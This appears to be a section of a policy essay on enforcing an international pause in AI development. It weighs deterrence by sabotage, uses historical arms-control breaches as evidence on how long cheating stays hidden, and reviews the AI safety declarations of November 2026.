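Threatening to disrupt another state's AI research is an attractive response to the first-mover problem because even a weak rival can do it. A follower far behind gains little by threatening to restart its own research, but it might still be able to disrupt the leader's. But the threat works only under demanding conditions. The rival must notice the project in time, be able to delay it by more than a few weeks, and convince the other side that it would act. It must also make clear that it will leave a country alone if that country holds back, because otherwise holding back brings no benefit.

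Detecting a rival's secret project in time is hard for the same reasons that verification is hard, and mistakes do more harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival starts a secret bid for dominance in a given year, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of such bids but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. About 49% of their alarms would be correct. A country that responded to a false alarm by restarting its research would lose the benefits of the pause, while one that responded with sabotage would have attacked a rival that had done nothing wrong.

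Sabotage could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, and consider it especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Under mutual assured destruction, countries threatened to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a country to strike first, based on a forecast of what an AI system will soon be able to do. AI progress is also gradual, so a rival could advance in small steps that each seem too minor to justify a war.

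The risk of war makes a threat of sabotage less believable. In Gan's game, a country that discovers cheating in time expects a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts, and an honest joint pause is worth 2.5. Suppose that sabotage either restores the pause or starts a war. If war is worth 0, the game's value for a disaster before costs, sabotage is better than restarting as long as the chance of war is below 60%. If war is worth −10, the chance must be below 12%. A government considering a breakout might guess that its nuclear-armed rival would not take that risk.

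The threat may not last either. Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum for the point that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. A leader could spread its work over many sites or use its own AI to defend them. Rivals who expected this would feel pressure to act early, when they knew least about the project.

Deterrence by sabotage therefore seems a poor substitute for an agreement, but it might support one, because the possibility of an attack gives both countries a reason to prefer inspections.

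### What earlier cheats gained

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, and then expanded its secret programme, on which tens of thousands of people worked. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the work, described the programme in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999).

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. In 1979 an anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they got their first detailed inside account of the Soviet biological weapons program only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia was responsible for the leak.

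The Soviet Union gained a large lead in biological weapons, since the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The lead did not give it a decisive advantage before it collapsed in 1991, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack and Soviet leaders could not threaten anyone with weapons they denied having.

This history supports the fear that a great power will cheat on a huge scale, even when it has little to gain. It also shows that cheating can stay hidden for years without inspections. One defector in 17 years is a rate of about 0.005 findings a month, less than a sixth of the 0.032 that Gan's main example requires at the start of a pause. At the lower rate, the chance of exposing cheating within 12 months is about 6%. Counting the Sverdlovsk leak as a second finding would roughly double that chance.

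The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is much less reassuring about the value of a secret AI lead. A hidden stock of biological weapons does nothing until someone uses it, whereas a hidden AI model can start improving its successor at once. The United States could also tolerate the breach because it had decided it did not need such weapons. AI should be easier to police in one respect, because a large training run is hard to disguise, while a biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory.

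Nuclear agreements had better monitoring, and their record is mixed:

| Agreement | Main checks | Breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | International inspections | North Korea's weapons programme | Inspectors found discrepancies in 1992, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet Union dismantled it unfinished |
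| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | A Russian missile, according to the United States | The United States made the accusation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019 |

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best example in favour of verification. It was so large and took so long to build that the United States had years to object before it became operational. A huge new data centre would also give rivals time to object, but a secret training run on existing chips would not. North Korea's case shows that detection achieves little without an effective response. Inspectors had evidence of a false declaration 14 years before the first nuclear test, but the other powers never found a threat or an offer that stopped the programme.

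These checks took decades to develop. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections, in 1946, and it was 42 years before American and Soviet inspectors began routine visits to each other's missile sites in 1988. Plan A allows six years between its agreement and its pause. The comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because governments now have satellites and long experience of inspections, which the negotiators of 1946 lacked. Gan adds that cooperation between rivals is easier when they are few and share a large stake, and a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

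Small errors in verification also mattered less between the nuclear powers. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. A country that hid another 60 would have gained almost nothing, because they would have added only 1% to an arsenal that could already destroy its rival. But 1% of the world's AI compute might be enough for a serious secret project, so an AI agreement may need more accurate verification than the nuclear treaties had, and need it sooner.

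### The declarations of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was one of three international initiatives in November 2026 that addressed AI safety more broadly. France, Canada and four other countries signed it on 9 November, together with ten companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the United States nor China signed. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

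On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, and Britain would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

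None of the three would stop a defector. A country that secretly trained a much stronger model would not exceed any agreed limit, face inspectors with a right of entry or incur a penalty. The Paris Call's alerts might reveal an accident at a signatory's lab, but a government that wanted to hide a project would not send one. The independent checks in the Manchester Compact could be more useful, since both the United States and China belong to the G20. But the checks would have to be compulsory and cover the pace of development as well as the safety of finished models, and as of early December Britain had not yet negotiated any of this.
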